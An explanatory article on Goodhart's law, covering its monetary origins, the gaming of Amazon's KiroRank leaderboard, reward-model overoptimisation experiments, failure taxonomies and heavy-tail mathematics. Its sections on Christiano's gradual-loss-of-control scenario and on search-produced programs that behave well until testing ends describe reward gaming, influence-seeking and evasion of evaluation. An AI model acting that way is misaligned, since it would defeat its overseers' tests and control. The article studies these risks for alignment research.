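# Goodhart's law and gradual loss of control in a society that depends on automated optimisation

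## Goodhart's law and the claim that failure could be gradual

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or machines optimise for the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975, and people now apply it to school tests, citation counts, company targets and the training of artificial intelligence. In AI safety, it is the starting point for the worry that as a society hands more and more decisions to automated systems, each optimising something measurable, it might lose the ability to steer itself. The loss might be so slow that nobody could say when it happened.

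### A leaderboard at Amazon

For part of 2026 Amazon had an internal leaderboard, KiroRank, which ranked employees by how much they used the company's AI tools, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text (about three quarters of a word each) that an AI model reads or writes. Token use was a reasonable rough guide to who was getting work done with AI, since an engineer who writes and tests a lot of code with AI uses a lot of tokens. Executives elsewhere took a similar view. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

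Some employees then gave AI agents (programs that carry out series of tasks on their own) pointless jobs to climb the ranking, and Amazon's cloud costs went up, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, which relays Financial Times reporting. A senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and Amazon withdrew the leaderboard.

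A few terms make it easier to say what went wrong. The *goal*, G, is what people actually want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here that is useful work. The *proxy*, M, is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, here tokens. The *discrepancy*, written with the Greek letter ξ (xi), is the gap between the two, so that

M = G + ξ

Suppose all three are measured in the same points. Ann does 70 points of useful work and wastes 5 points' worth of tokens, so she scores 75. Ben does 40 points of useful work and leaves agents running overnight for another 60, so he scores 100 and ranks first. Before the board existed, Ben had no reason to run the agents. Everyone's ξ was small, so ranking people by tokens would have put them in roughly the right order.

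*Optimisation pressure* is how hard someone searches or selects among the options for a high proxy score. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make this precise by keeping only the share α of options with the highest M and asking whether M and G still rise together among them. A smaller α means more pressure, so keeping the top 1% applies much more than keeping the top half. An option can survive the cut because its G is high or because its ξ is high, so a proxy that tracks G very well across all the options may be a poor guide among those kept. How poor depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use *overoptimisation* for pressure beyond the point where more of it still helps, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

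The Amazon story is limited as evidence because nobody outside the company knows how much of the token use was waste, and nobody has published a measure of the useful work (G). It does illustrate well how little incentive people need to game a metric. A company spokesperson told Business Insider that the leaderboard was an informal initiative, according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*, and the numbers officially played no part in performance reviews. But Amazon also wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, and one employee quoted in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* said that managers were looking at the figures anyway.

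Amazon kept measuring but moved to "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as AI-generated code that is actually useful. In October, Tilo (2026) reported a revised guideline for the software engineer role in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. *Proxy repair* means noticing that a proxy no longer matches the goal, then changing the proxy or restricting its use. The repaired version is still a proxy, though, and someone has to decide which code is useful.

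### From monetary targets to a proverb

Goodhart's own case concerned inflation. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control it but could not set it directly, so they hoped to influence it by managing monetary aggregates, which are defined totals of cash and bank deposits. Each country picked the aggregate that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and turmoil of 1973–74 would account for some of this, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney he remarked that any regularity economists observe in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

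Goodhart calls his law a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited empirical observation, and he did not mean it as a theorem. The description comes from his first-person account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

The British episode behind the remark was more complicated than the proverb suggests. In 1971 the Bank of England moved to replace its direct ceilings on bank lending with a more market-based system, and to end the cartel through which the big banks had fixed interest rates. Officials still trusted ratios a good deal. Banks had to hold a certain proportion of liquid assets, so officials hoped to restrain lending by limiting the supply of those assets. In *Competition and Credit Control*, a memoir of the reform, Goodhart (2014) explains why this was unlikely to work. Commercial bills, a form of short-term business borrowing, counted as liquid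 assets, and banks could produce more of them by adjusting interest rates so that firms borrowed on bills instead of taking ordinary loans. Banks could also bid for more deposits once the cartel had ended.

A Bank of England study from 1974, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, compared its equations' forecasts with what happened after the 1971 reform. Narrow money mostly behaved as expected. Total holdings of broad money grew persistently faster than predicted, which the study attributed to the reform having changed how the deposit banks behaved.

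It is hard to tell whether Goodhart's law or deregulation broke the relationship, because the targeting and the reform arrived together. According to *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73*, the Bank and the Treasury were already following money supply objectives from 1971. Those objectives were unpublished, and banks could hardly game a target they didn't know about, so gaming probably wasn't the cause.

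Two related ideas date from the same years. The Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas, is that relationships estimated from past data reflect how people behaved under past policy, so they may not hold under a new one. Goodhart regards this as the core of his own law, and as the part with a proper analysis behind it. He adds that the authorities respond to targets too, which Lucas's version leaves out. Once they have announced a target, they want to claim success, and they may tolerate manipulation they can plainly see. The American psychologist Donald Campbell was arguing that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the process it is supposed to monitor. His example was achievement tests. Once scores become the aim of teaching, they become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

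The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came two decades later, from outside economics. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which was about the audit of British universities, where an upper-second degree gave examiners less information about individual students the more everyone expected to get one. She took the law from Hoskin (1996), who had stated it in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and blamed the modern invention of accountability.

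The popular version makes a different claim from Goodhart's. He warned that when a policymaker tries to control one quantity by changing another, the relationship between them may stop holding, even if nobody cheats. British monetary policy fits that description. Hoskin and Strathern were writing about evaluation, where a number stops being informative because the people it grades respond to it, and KiroRank fits their wording well. The popular version is also much more confident, since it replaces Goodhart's "will tend to collapse" with "ceases". As a mathematical claim, it is false. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes cases where the proxy's correlation with the goal fades towards zero while harder optimisation keeps producing more of the goal. Goodhart's "tend to" is therefore more accurate, and an argument that needs every proxy to fail has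 a serious weakness.

### How engineers train a system on a score

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Engineers typically start with random numbers, run the model on some examples and score the results. They then calculate whether a small increase or decrease in each number would have improved the score, make all those changes, and repeat the process an enormous number of times. Nobody specifies how the model should do the task. What the score leaves out matters a great deal because the changes are based only on the score.

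Even the simplest kind of training involves a proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of a model that learns to make predictions from labelled data. The goal (G) is accuracy on cases the model has never seen. Nobody can compute this in advance, so engineers maximise accuracy on a sample they have (M). A model that in effect memorises the sample scores very well on M but poorly on G. Statisticians call this overfitting, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard it as an instance of Goodhart's law.

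In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries something (a move in a game, an answer to a question, a long series of steps on a computer) and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works for tasks where nobody can write down the correct output in advance but somebody can score an attempt. The score is easy to define in a game but harder to define for a task like giving a customer a helpful answer.

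The usual workaround is a *reward model*. People pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and engineers train a second model to predict those choices. The second model can then score any answer automatically, and the first model is trained to get high scores. This creates two possible sources of discrepancy. People may prefer an answer that sounds right to a correct one, and the reward model may mispredict what people would prefer, especially for answers unlike those they compared.

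Automation raises optimisation pressure partly by increasing the number of options tested. A manager who chooses the best of 20 advertising slogans selects one in 20, while a program that tests a million variants selects one in a million. If an odd slogan gets clicks for a bad reason, the program is far more likely to find it, and to find it quickly, perhaps before anyone has looked at the consequences. But the loss of human judgement on each option may matter more than either the number of options or the speed. The manager reads all 20 slogans and drops the one that is a lie, even though nobody listed honesty as a criterion. In doing so, the manager informally checks the slogans against G, which a search that responds only to M does not do.

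Automation also makes it easier for the people being measured to game the metric. Amazon's staff, for example, used agents to enter useless prompts.

### The route in five steps

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), argued that this could scale up to a whole society. He thinks an AI catastrophe would probably look different from the stereotype, in which one powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise. He says that none of his individual concerns is new.

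Christiano starts by distinguishing tasks that can be solved by trial and error from those that can't. You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and seeing which ones work. But that method won't help you work out with Bob whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether you succeeded. Institutions already tend to favour what they can measure. Machine learning makes measurable tasks much easier, and Christiano expects the gap between the two kinds of task to widen.

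He tells the story in two parts, one about proxies and one about systems that pursue influence. Laid out as a chain, it has five steps:

1. Automated systems take over more of the work of society, and they optimise proxies, since proxies are what people can measure.
2. For a while people cope. They notice when a proxy comes apart from the goal, improve it, or impose ad hoc restrictions.
3. Human understanding falls behind. The whole arrangement becomes too complex for people to repair by thinking it through, so they automate the repair as well, and the automated repair pursues a measurable objective of its own.
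4. Institutions drift away from human purposes. Companies, police forces and legislatures keep producing good numbers while the numbers mean less and less, and large attempts at reform run into millions of optimisers pushing the other way.
5. Influence-seeking systems, meaning ones whose behaviour gains or keeps power and resources for themselves whatever their assigned task, gain ground. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and some shock sets off that failure.

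"Gradual" describes the first four steps better than the fifth. Christiano calls the slow version "going out with a whimper". For a while, people really would get richer, and educated observers would disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong. The fifth step could end with a "bang", though he also allows for a quiet ending in which leaders give orders one day and find that nothing happens.

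Each step can fail to follow from the one before. A proxy may be good enough for the pressure that people actually put on it, and many are. Repair may keep up, particularly if automated tools help people see what is going on rather than merely replacing them. Falling understanding need not bring drift, since most passengers don't know how an aircraft works but can still tell whether it gets them to their destination. The move to the fifth step is the most speculative. Asked how often training would produce influence-seeking systems rather than ones that simply do the job, Christiano answers, "I don't know". He also gives a reason for hope, which is that training modifies successful systems a little at a time, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

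Christiano presents these as the most important problems if people fail to get AI systems to try to do what their operators want. He also assumes that AI spreads fairly widely before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. If progress were fast enough, he thinks the same basic problems would occur inside a single AI laboratory.

It is easy to overestimate how likely a chain like this is, because each step sounds plausible when read right after the previous one. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be about one in three. The 80% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities. But the danger doesn't require all five steps. The first four would be a serious loss even if no system ever sought influence, and influence-seeking systems could cause a disaster even if institutions had barely drifted.

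## Four ways a proxy breaks when it is optimised

Suppose a city buys an automated tutor to help its children read better. The goal (G) is that they understand what they read, including whole books. The proxy (M) is a test of short passages with multiple-choice questions. The tutor creates lesson programmes, tries each one on a group of children and keeps the ones that produce the best scores. Scores rise, but a year later teachers find that the children don't read much better than before. Several different things could have gone wrong, and the city's best response depends on which one did.

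Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant, distinguish four ways a proxy can fail when it is optimised. Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. Extremal failure comes from pushing the proxy beyond the range in which people had seen it work. Causal failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Adversarial failure occurs when another party with its own goals breaks the link between the proxy and the original goal. The four often occur together.

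### Regressional failure

Suppose the tutor has tried a thousand programmes. A programme's average score depends partly on how well it teaches reading and partly on luck, such as whether the test included a passage about football and the group was full of football fans. The programme with the top score probably teaches well, but it probably also had good luck, since it had to beat 999 others, so the city should expect it to teach less well than its score suggests.

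There is a simple formula for how much less if G and the discrepancy ξ are independent and both have normal distributions (the familiar bell curve). Measure everything relative to the average programme, so that both means are zero. Then

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

The left side is the average goal value among programmes that scored m. Var stands for variance, which measures how widely a quantity is spread. Since M is G plus independent noise, its variance is the sum of their variances, and the fraction is the share that comes from real differences in teaching. If the two variances are equal, the share is one half, so a score of 2 predicts a goal value of 1. If the noise has three times the variance of the goal, the same score predicts only 0.5. Individual programmes vary around these averages. With both variances equal to 1, about 8% of the programmes that score exactly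 2 teach worse than the average programme.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version of the formula that allows for other means and holds approximately for noise confined to a narrow range. They interpret it as dividing the effort spent optimising M between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances. Under these assumptions, a higher score always predicts more of the goal. With equal variances, a score of 4 predicts a goal value of 2, which is lower than the score but higher than the 1 predicted by a score of 2. When they optimised against reward models, the true score eventually fell, so they concluded that either the noise broke the assumptions or another kind of failure was involved. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a very weak Goodhart's law when the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is normally distributed,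 but a potentially strong one when it has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution.

The natural remedy is to shrink each score towards the average before comparing programmes, which gives a Bayes estimate. If every score is equally noisy, the ranking doesn't change, so the city picks the same programme but with more realistic expectations. If some scores are noisier than others, shrinking can change the choice. Suppose programme A scored 3 in a small trial, where the noise had three times the variance of the goal, and programme B scored 2 in a larger trial, where the variances were equal. A shrinks to 0.75 and B to 1, so B is the better choice.

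*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more extreme case, in which the true value has a variance of 1 and the measurement is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal odds. A measurement of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, while a measurement of −8 almost certainly means 2, so the option that looks much worse is the better one. However, a Bayes estimate is often too hard to compute, and it is reliable only if its assumptions include something close to the truth. An easier precaution is to test the winning programme again, because the luck that helped it win probably won't recur. Neither method removes the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable, since any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the highest scorers.

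### Extremal failure

Before the tutor arrived, the city's schools spent between 5% and 20% of their reading lessons on short passages with questions. The schools that did more of this had higher scores and better readers. The tutor raises the share to 90% because scores keep rising. The children now rarely read a whole book. No school had taught this way before, so the city's records contain no evidence about whether high scores still mean good reading.

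Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can go wrong. One is *model insufficiency*, where the city's model of the relationship was too simple. The benefit of practising on short passages may have been tapering off all along, but the curve looked straight between 5% and 20%. More data, or data from a wider range, might have revealed this.

The other is a *change in regime*, where the relationship changes beyond some point, so even a perfect understanding of the observed range wouldn't be enough to predict what happens outside it. For example, children who practise enough may discover that they can answer many of the questions without reading the passage. Suppose that up to a score of 80 a child's reading ability equals the score, and that above 80 it is 30 points lower. A child who scores 78 then reads at a level of 78, and one who scores 90 reads at 60. A tutor that keeps only the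 programmes that produce scores of 90 therefore rejects programmes that produce better readers.

Extremal failure is worse than regressional failure with normal noise, where the winner is less good than it looks but still the best choice. It is also harder to foresee. *Embedded Agency* points out that mild optimisation may reveal no problem, and stronger optimisation can then bring a sharp change. Gao and colleagues expected extremal failure to account for most of the decline they saw. In their example, a reward model is trained on answers where longer was always better. It may then keep scoring longer answers higher without limit, even though extra length stops helping at some point. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

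The remedy is to optimise less hard. Taylor's 2015 proposal, *quantilisation*, starts from a set of options that people have reason to trust on average, such as the programmes that ordinary teachers already use. Suppose the test overstates their value by at most 0.05 points on average. The city ranks the programmes by score and picks one at random from the top 10%. In the worst case, all the overstatement falls in that top 10%, where it averages 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 points. If the city picked from only the top 1%, the worst case would be 5 points. In general, if the average overstatement is at most c and the city picks from the top fraction f, the expected overstatement of its pick is at most c/f.

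The bound is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know which programmes are bad. But somebody still has to choose the trusted collection and estimate c, and *Embedded Agency* adds that people will be tempted to lower f. Each small reduction will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until something fails, possibly suddenly. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) suggests a simpler version of the same idea, which is to use a metric to set a standard instead of as something to maximise. The city could ask the tutor to get every child to 80 and give it no credit for anything higher.

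### Causal failure

Good readers tend to do well on reading tests, but raising a child's score doesn't necessarily make the child read better. Time spent absorbed in a book is different, because it helps produce a good reader. In past data both numbers go up with reading ability, and the correlations alone don't show which of them produces it. The difference matters when someone tries to improve reading by raising one of the numbers. *Embedded Agency* compares choosing the wrong one to carrying an umbrella in order to make it rain. In Manheim's example, pupils who sit near the front of a class typically get better grades, but the relationship will probably disappear if a teacher moves the weakest pupils there.

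Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways of intervening that have this effect. The crudest is to set the metric directly, as the tutor would if it also marked the tests and did so generously. Another is to act on something between reading ability and the score. Good readers recognise more words, which helps them on the test, so the tutor could drill the 400 words that the test uses most. Every child would then recognise those words, and recognising them would no longer be much evidence of how well a child reads.

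Finally, the city can act on a shared cause of reading and test scores, such as concentration. Training children to concentrate may well help them read. But once nearly all of them concentrate well, differences in concentration no longer put the good readers at the top of the test, so the city can learn less from scores about who can read. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the overall outcome need not be worse than before. However, further optimisation of the score becomes less effective and may become counterproductive.

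Causal failure can happen even to someone who understands the system correctly. An engineer with an accurate map of wind speeds could build so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind. But causal failure requires an intervention, so if the city only chose among existing programmes by their scores, it would risk just regressional and extremal failures.

The city can avoid this by asking what would happen to reading if it changed the thing it is measuring. Manheim (2023) calls this causal forethought in *Building less-flawed metrics*, and recommends writing down how the change is supposed to bring about the goal. He describes a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and who then awards part of the grade for the number of questions. Pupils would probably ask a lot of questions, some of which would get in the way of learning. An experiment is more reliable, if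 the city can afford one. It could give the word drill to half the children at random, then ask all of them to read a chapter of a book and retell it. If the drilled children did better on the test but no better on the chapter, the drill would be raising M without raising G. This is more expensive than looking at scores, because somebody has to listen to the children.

### Adversarial failure

Suppose the publisher that supplies the tutor's programmes also wants schools to buy its workbooks. It knows that the city will choose programmes by score, and that a programme gets a few extra marks if its exercises look like the test. So it offers two sorts of programme that teach reading equally well, but only the sort that needs workbooks has exercises that look like the test. Half the catalogue needs no workbooks, so nothing seems wrong. But when the city picks the highest scorers, all of them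 need workbooks.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this Campbell's law, after Donald Campbell's warning about social indicators. They class it as *adversarial misalignment*, in which another party selects among the options first, knowing how the regulator (here the city) will select later. In their simple model, the other party favours options with a high product of its own goal and the noise in the regulator's metric. If the noise averages zero, this product is uncorrelated with the party's goal across all the options. The two are correlated only among the options the regulator keeps, so even a little selection in advance can redirect the regulator's choice.

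Their other sub-types, which they call *cobra effects*, arise when the city pays for results. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Say the city gives schools a bonus for high average scores. In a normal cobra effect, a school changes something the city had treated as fixed, such as who takes the test. It might send its weakest readers on a museum trip that day. In a non-causal cobra effect, a school only selects harder on the score, perhaps by trying hundreds of tutor settings and keeping the one that scores highest. This makes regressional or extremal failure worse.

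Nobody in these examples has to be hostile to the children or the city; their goals only have to differ from the city's. The publisher may sincerely believe in its workbooks, and the head teacher may need the bonus to keep a librarian. Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defines failures between several agents without requiring malice from any of them, and in what he calls accidental steering, the agents may even have compatible goals. Imagine that a reading tutor, a maths tutor and a science tutor each add 40 minutes of screen time a day, and that children stop learning after 90. Each tutor is harmless by itself, but together they add 120 minutes. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that the gap is a property of the proxy and doesn't depend on the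 optimiser's intent.

Some cases are deliberate. For example, some electricity markets set prices with a known optimisation procedure, so a power plant's owner can plan maintenance to move prices in its own favour. Manheim notes that Enron did this legally.

The other party can also arise from the search itself. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some options that carry out adversarial strategies. A tutor that searches over programs able to plan and to model the city's tests might find such an option, though a tutor that only rearranges exercises is unlikely to. Such a program could do better by behaving well until testing was over, so a trial under mild optimisation would be a poor way to find it. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their 2022 models to be powerful enough for such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for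 models that were.

These remedies try to change what the other party knows or what it gains. Manheim suggests keeping the metric secret, choosing it after people have acted, randomising how much each part counts, and combining several measures. The city could draw each year's test at random from several formats, including retelling a chapter. Combining measures also helps with what a single test leaves out. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's measured performance, science, art and physical education do not count towards the result. The remedies have drawbacks. Schools may reasonably object to a standard that nobody told them about, and choosing a metric afterwards creates opportunities for corruption. Secrecy is also likely to work less well against software that trains on the scores, because the scores reveal a good deal about what the test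 rewards.

### Objections to the taxonomy

The most serious objection is that regressional failure isn't what Goodhart was talking about. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues this using basketball. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so choosing the tallest person won't get you the best player. But if taller people are better on average at every height, then height is as good a guide after you start selecting on it as before, and no regularity has collapsed. The post suggests reserving Goodhart's name for cases where optimisation fails by more than the error expected from any imperfect correlation.

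This seems right as a point about Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, and the British banks that could create more liquid assets when officials tried to limit them are better examples of causal or adversarial failure. The category is still useful in practice, since a city that pays for an improvement of 2 and gets 1 has made an expensive mistake. But it can't support much of an argument for catastrophe, because every proxy is imperfect, and optimising harder would still help if well-behaved noise were the only problem.

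The same post complains that "adversarial" is too broad. It covers a publisher with workbooks to sell, a school that hides its weak readers and a program that behaves well only during tests, and a remedy that works for one may be useless for another. Manheim largely accepts this. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* he calls the treatment in the joint paper incomplete and too focused on a regulator and an agent, and he proposes five categories instead:

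- accidental steering
- coordination failure, where agents clash although their goals are compatible
- adversarial misalignment
- feeding another system false or filtered information
- co-opting another system's goal, for instance by changing its reward function

He wasn't sure that the list was complete or that its items didn't overlap.

A related complaint is that the first three variants describe how a proxy breaks, while "adversarial" describes who breaks it. Replying to the post, Manheim says that all failures between agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, it would be clearer to treat how a proxy breaks and who breaks it as separate questions. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) does roughly this, listing regressional, extremal, tampering and generalisation as mechanisms, then separating cases that arise from honest attempts to optimise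 the proxy from those that arise from deliberate exploitation. This is tidier, though the generalisation category includes outside changes in the environment, which can spoil a proxy that nobody is optimising.

The labels are hard to apply to real systems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the taxonomy helps researchers formulate tests but doesn't establish which mechanism produced a given failure of a language model. For example, Gao and colleagues use long-winded answers to illustrate both extremal failure, where extra length helps up to a point, and causal failure, where informative answers happen to be long but padding never helps. You can't tell which it is just by seeing a model write too much. To get some evidence, you could add a moderate amount of padding to short answers and ask people whether the answers had improved.

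*Embedded Agency* suggests that the variants tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. This order is plausible when the search itself produces the adversaries, but it doesn't hold for people, who are already good at gaming metrics, as Amazon's leaderboard showed.

The extremal and causal variants are the most likely sources of slow institutional drift, because they don't require anyone to have a competing aim and can continue for years while the numbers improve. The city could keep paying for higher scores in the sincere belief that reading was improving. Influence-seeking falls under the adversarial variant. A tutor that sought influence would have its own reason to produce good scores, such as getting the city to renew its contract.

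## How much optimisation a proxy can bear

A city that chooses reading programmes by test score needs to know how selective it can be before the scores mislead it. That depends on how often there are very large gaps between test scores and actual reading ability, and formulas exist for some simple cases.

### Thin and thick tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how small α, the share of options kept, can safely be when ξ is independent of G. Let ρ be the correlation between M and G across all the options, before any selection. It depends only on ε, the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal:

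ρ = 1 / √(1 + ε²), or equivalently ε = √(ρ⁻² − 1)

If the goal G and the proxy's error ξ are both normally distributed, the proxy stays usefully correlated with the goal among the selected options as long as the fraction selected, α, is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. When the correlation ρ between proxy and goal across all options is 0.99, this threshold is about one option in 50 billion.

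The result is very different if the goal has a maximum and ξ has a power-law tail, meaning that the chance of a discrepancy above x shrinks only as a fixed power of x. For thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that α shouldn't be smaller than about ε. With a correlation of 0.9, this allows selecting the top 49%, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A manager who picks one advertising slogan in 20 using a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 is therefore selecting more strictly than the rule allows.

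To see why, suppose that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that discrepancies are usually below 0.05 but the chance of one above x shrinks in proportion to x^−2.5. To score above 1.1, a perfect programme needs a discrepancy of 0.1 and a worthless one needs 1.1, so the perfect programme is about 400 times as likely to succeed. To score above 10, the perfect programme needs a discrepancy of 9 and the worthless one needs 10, so the perfect programme is only 1.3 times as likely to succeed. At 100, the two are almost equally likely to succeed. The programmes that pass have an average true value of 0.88 when the required score is 1.1, 0.52 when it is 10, and 0.50 when it is 100. The city would also average 0.50 by choosing at random.

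With normal noise, by contrast, a good programme's advantage grows as the bar rises. The advantage stays the same under exponential noise, however high the bar, so the goal rises and then levels off.

Thick tails can also make the correlation between score and true value negative among the programmes that pass the cutoff. In the example, a perfect programme has a true value of 1, so it needs a discrepancy above 9 to score above 10. Discrepancies above 9 average 15, which gives these programmes an average score of 16. A worthless programme has a true value of 0 and needs a discrepancy above 10. Those discrepancies average about 16.7, and so do the programmes' scores.

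The rule of thumb is rough, since it comes from a case where the goal has a maximum and the discrepancy is small. If the goal G and the discrepancy ξ both have power-law tails, the proxy is an excellent guide under hard selection as long as G has the thicker tail. If ξ has a much thicker tail, selecting hard enough eventually does harm, but the selection needed can be extreme. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, ε was 1/256 and the harm began only at around the top one in four million.

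### Four outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi define four outcomes as selection gets stricter without limit. The outcomes depend on two separate questions, whether the survivors are any good and whether the proxy can still rank them.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal | Correlation of M and G among the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Fades to zero |
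| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

In the benign case the goal keeps rising. Suppose G and ξ are independent and normal, both average zero, and their variances are 1 and 0.25. Then harder selection gives these results:

| Share kept | Average G among the survivors | Correlation of M and G among the survivors |
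|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0.89 |
| Top 10% | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Top 1% | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| Top one in a million | 4.4 | 0.35 |

The correlation falls because the survivors' scores are close together, so the differences between them are small compared with the noise. The survivors themselves are no worse. Someone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the measure was no longer a good one, and might stop selecting at the top 10% and give up most of the available gain.

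El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for cases where the correlation turns negative, which includes the thick-tailed example above. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve it for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. By their definition the same example is weak, because the goal only falls back to its average. Overoptimisation in that example loses everything that selection had gained, but it leaves the city no worse off than if it had picked programmes at random.

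### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

The result can be worse than a random choice only if large discrepancies tend to occur in bad options. For example, an hour that children spend memorising words that often appear on the test raises their scores but leaves them an hour less for reading. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this kind of trade-off, in which the things a proxy leaves out compete for resources with the things it includes.

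Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and work through two cases. In one of them G and ξ are still normal but have a covariance c. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, then for a very high bar m

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c)

With variances of 1 and 0.25, the survivors' average goal value is about 0.8m when c is zero. It is about 0.71m when c is 0.25, because the test overstates the value of good programmes, and about m when c is −0.25. The outcome is benign in all three cases, although dependence changes how fast the goal rises.

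In the other case, the discrepancy has a power-law tail, and the largest discrepancies belong to the options with the smallest G. As the bar rises, the average goal value falls to zero, its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is thinner. Once the bar is high, doubling it divides the average goal value by 4 if the density of the discrepancy falls as the cube of its size, and by 8 if it falls as the fourth power. So a thinner tail isn't always safer, and the link between ξ and G can matter as much as the tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case where the goal falls without limit because the tail gets thicker as the options get worse, even though the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G.

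Even normal noise isn't safe under dependence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, imagine that true values have a normal distribution and that only middling options, those within one standard deviation of the average, have noisy scores. Everything else is measured exactly. If the noise is large enough, nearly all the extremely high scorers are middling options that got lucky, and harder selection stops helping. (They say that the survivors' average true value ends up at 0. It works out at 1, one standard deviation above average, but the example still makes their point.)

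Feedback between a system and its users is one plausible source of large discrepancies between a proxy and its goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that adjusts what it shows to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' test underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. But the setting with the highest test score, 61,099, produced a real satisfaction of 986, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that a test on fixed data can miss a system's effect on its users.

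### Overoptimising a reward model

These models use distributions that somebody chose, but experiments on language models can show what happens without such a choice. In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a model could optimise a reward model before the results got worse.

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human judges, because asking people to judge the outputs at every stage would have been too expensive. This model's score, called the "gold" score, serves as G. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and checked the results against the gold score.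 In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

They measured optimisation by *KL divergence*, which is how far a trained model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. If the starting model has probabilities Q and the trained model has probabilities P, the KL divergence is the sum of P · log(P/Q) over all possible outputs, measured in nats. For example, if the starting model gives two answers equally often and the trained model always gives one of them, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.7 nats. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

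With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, these curves fitted well:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

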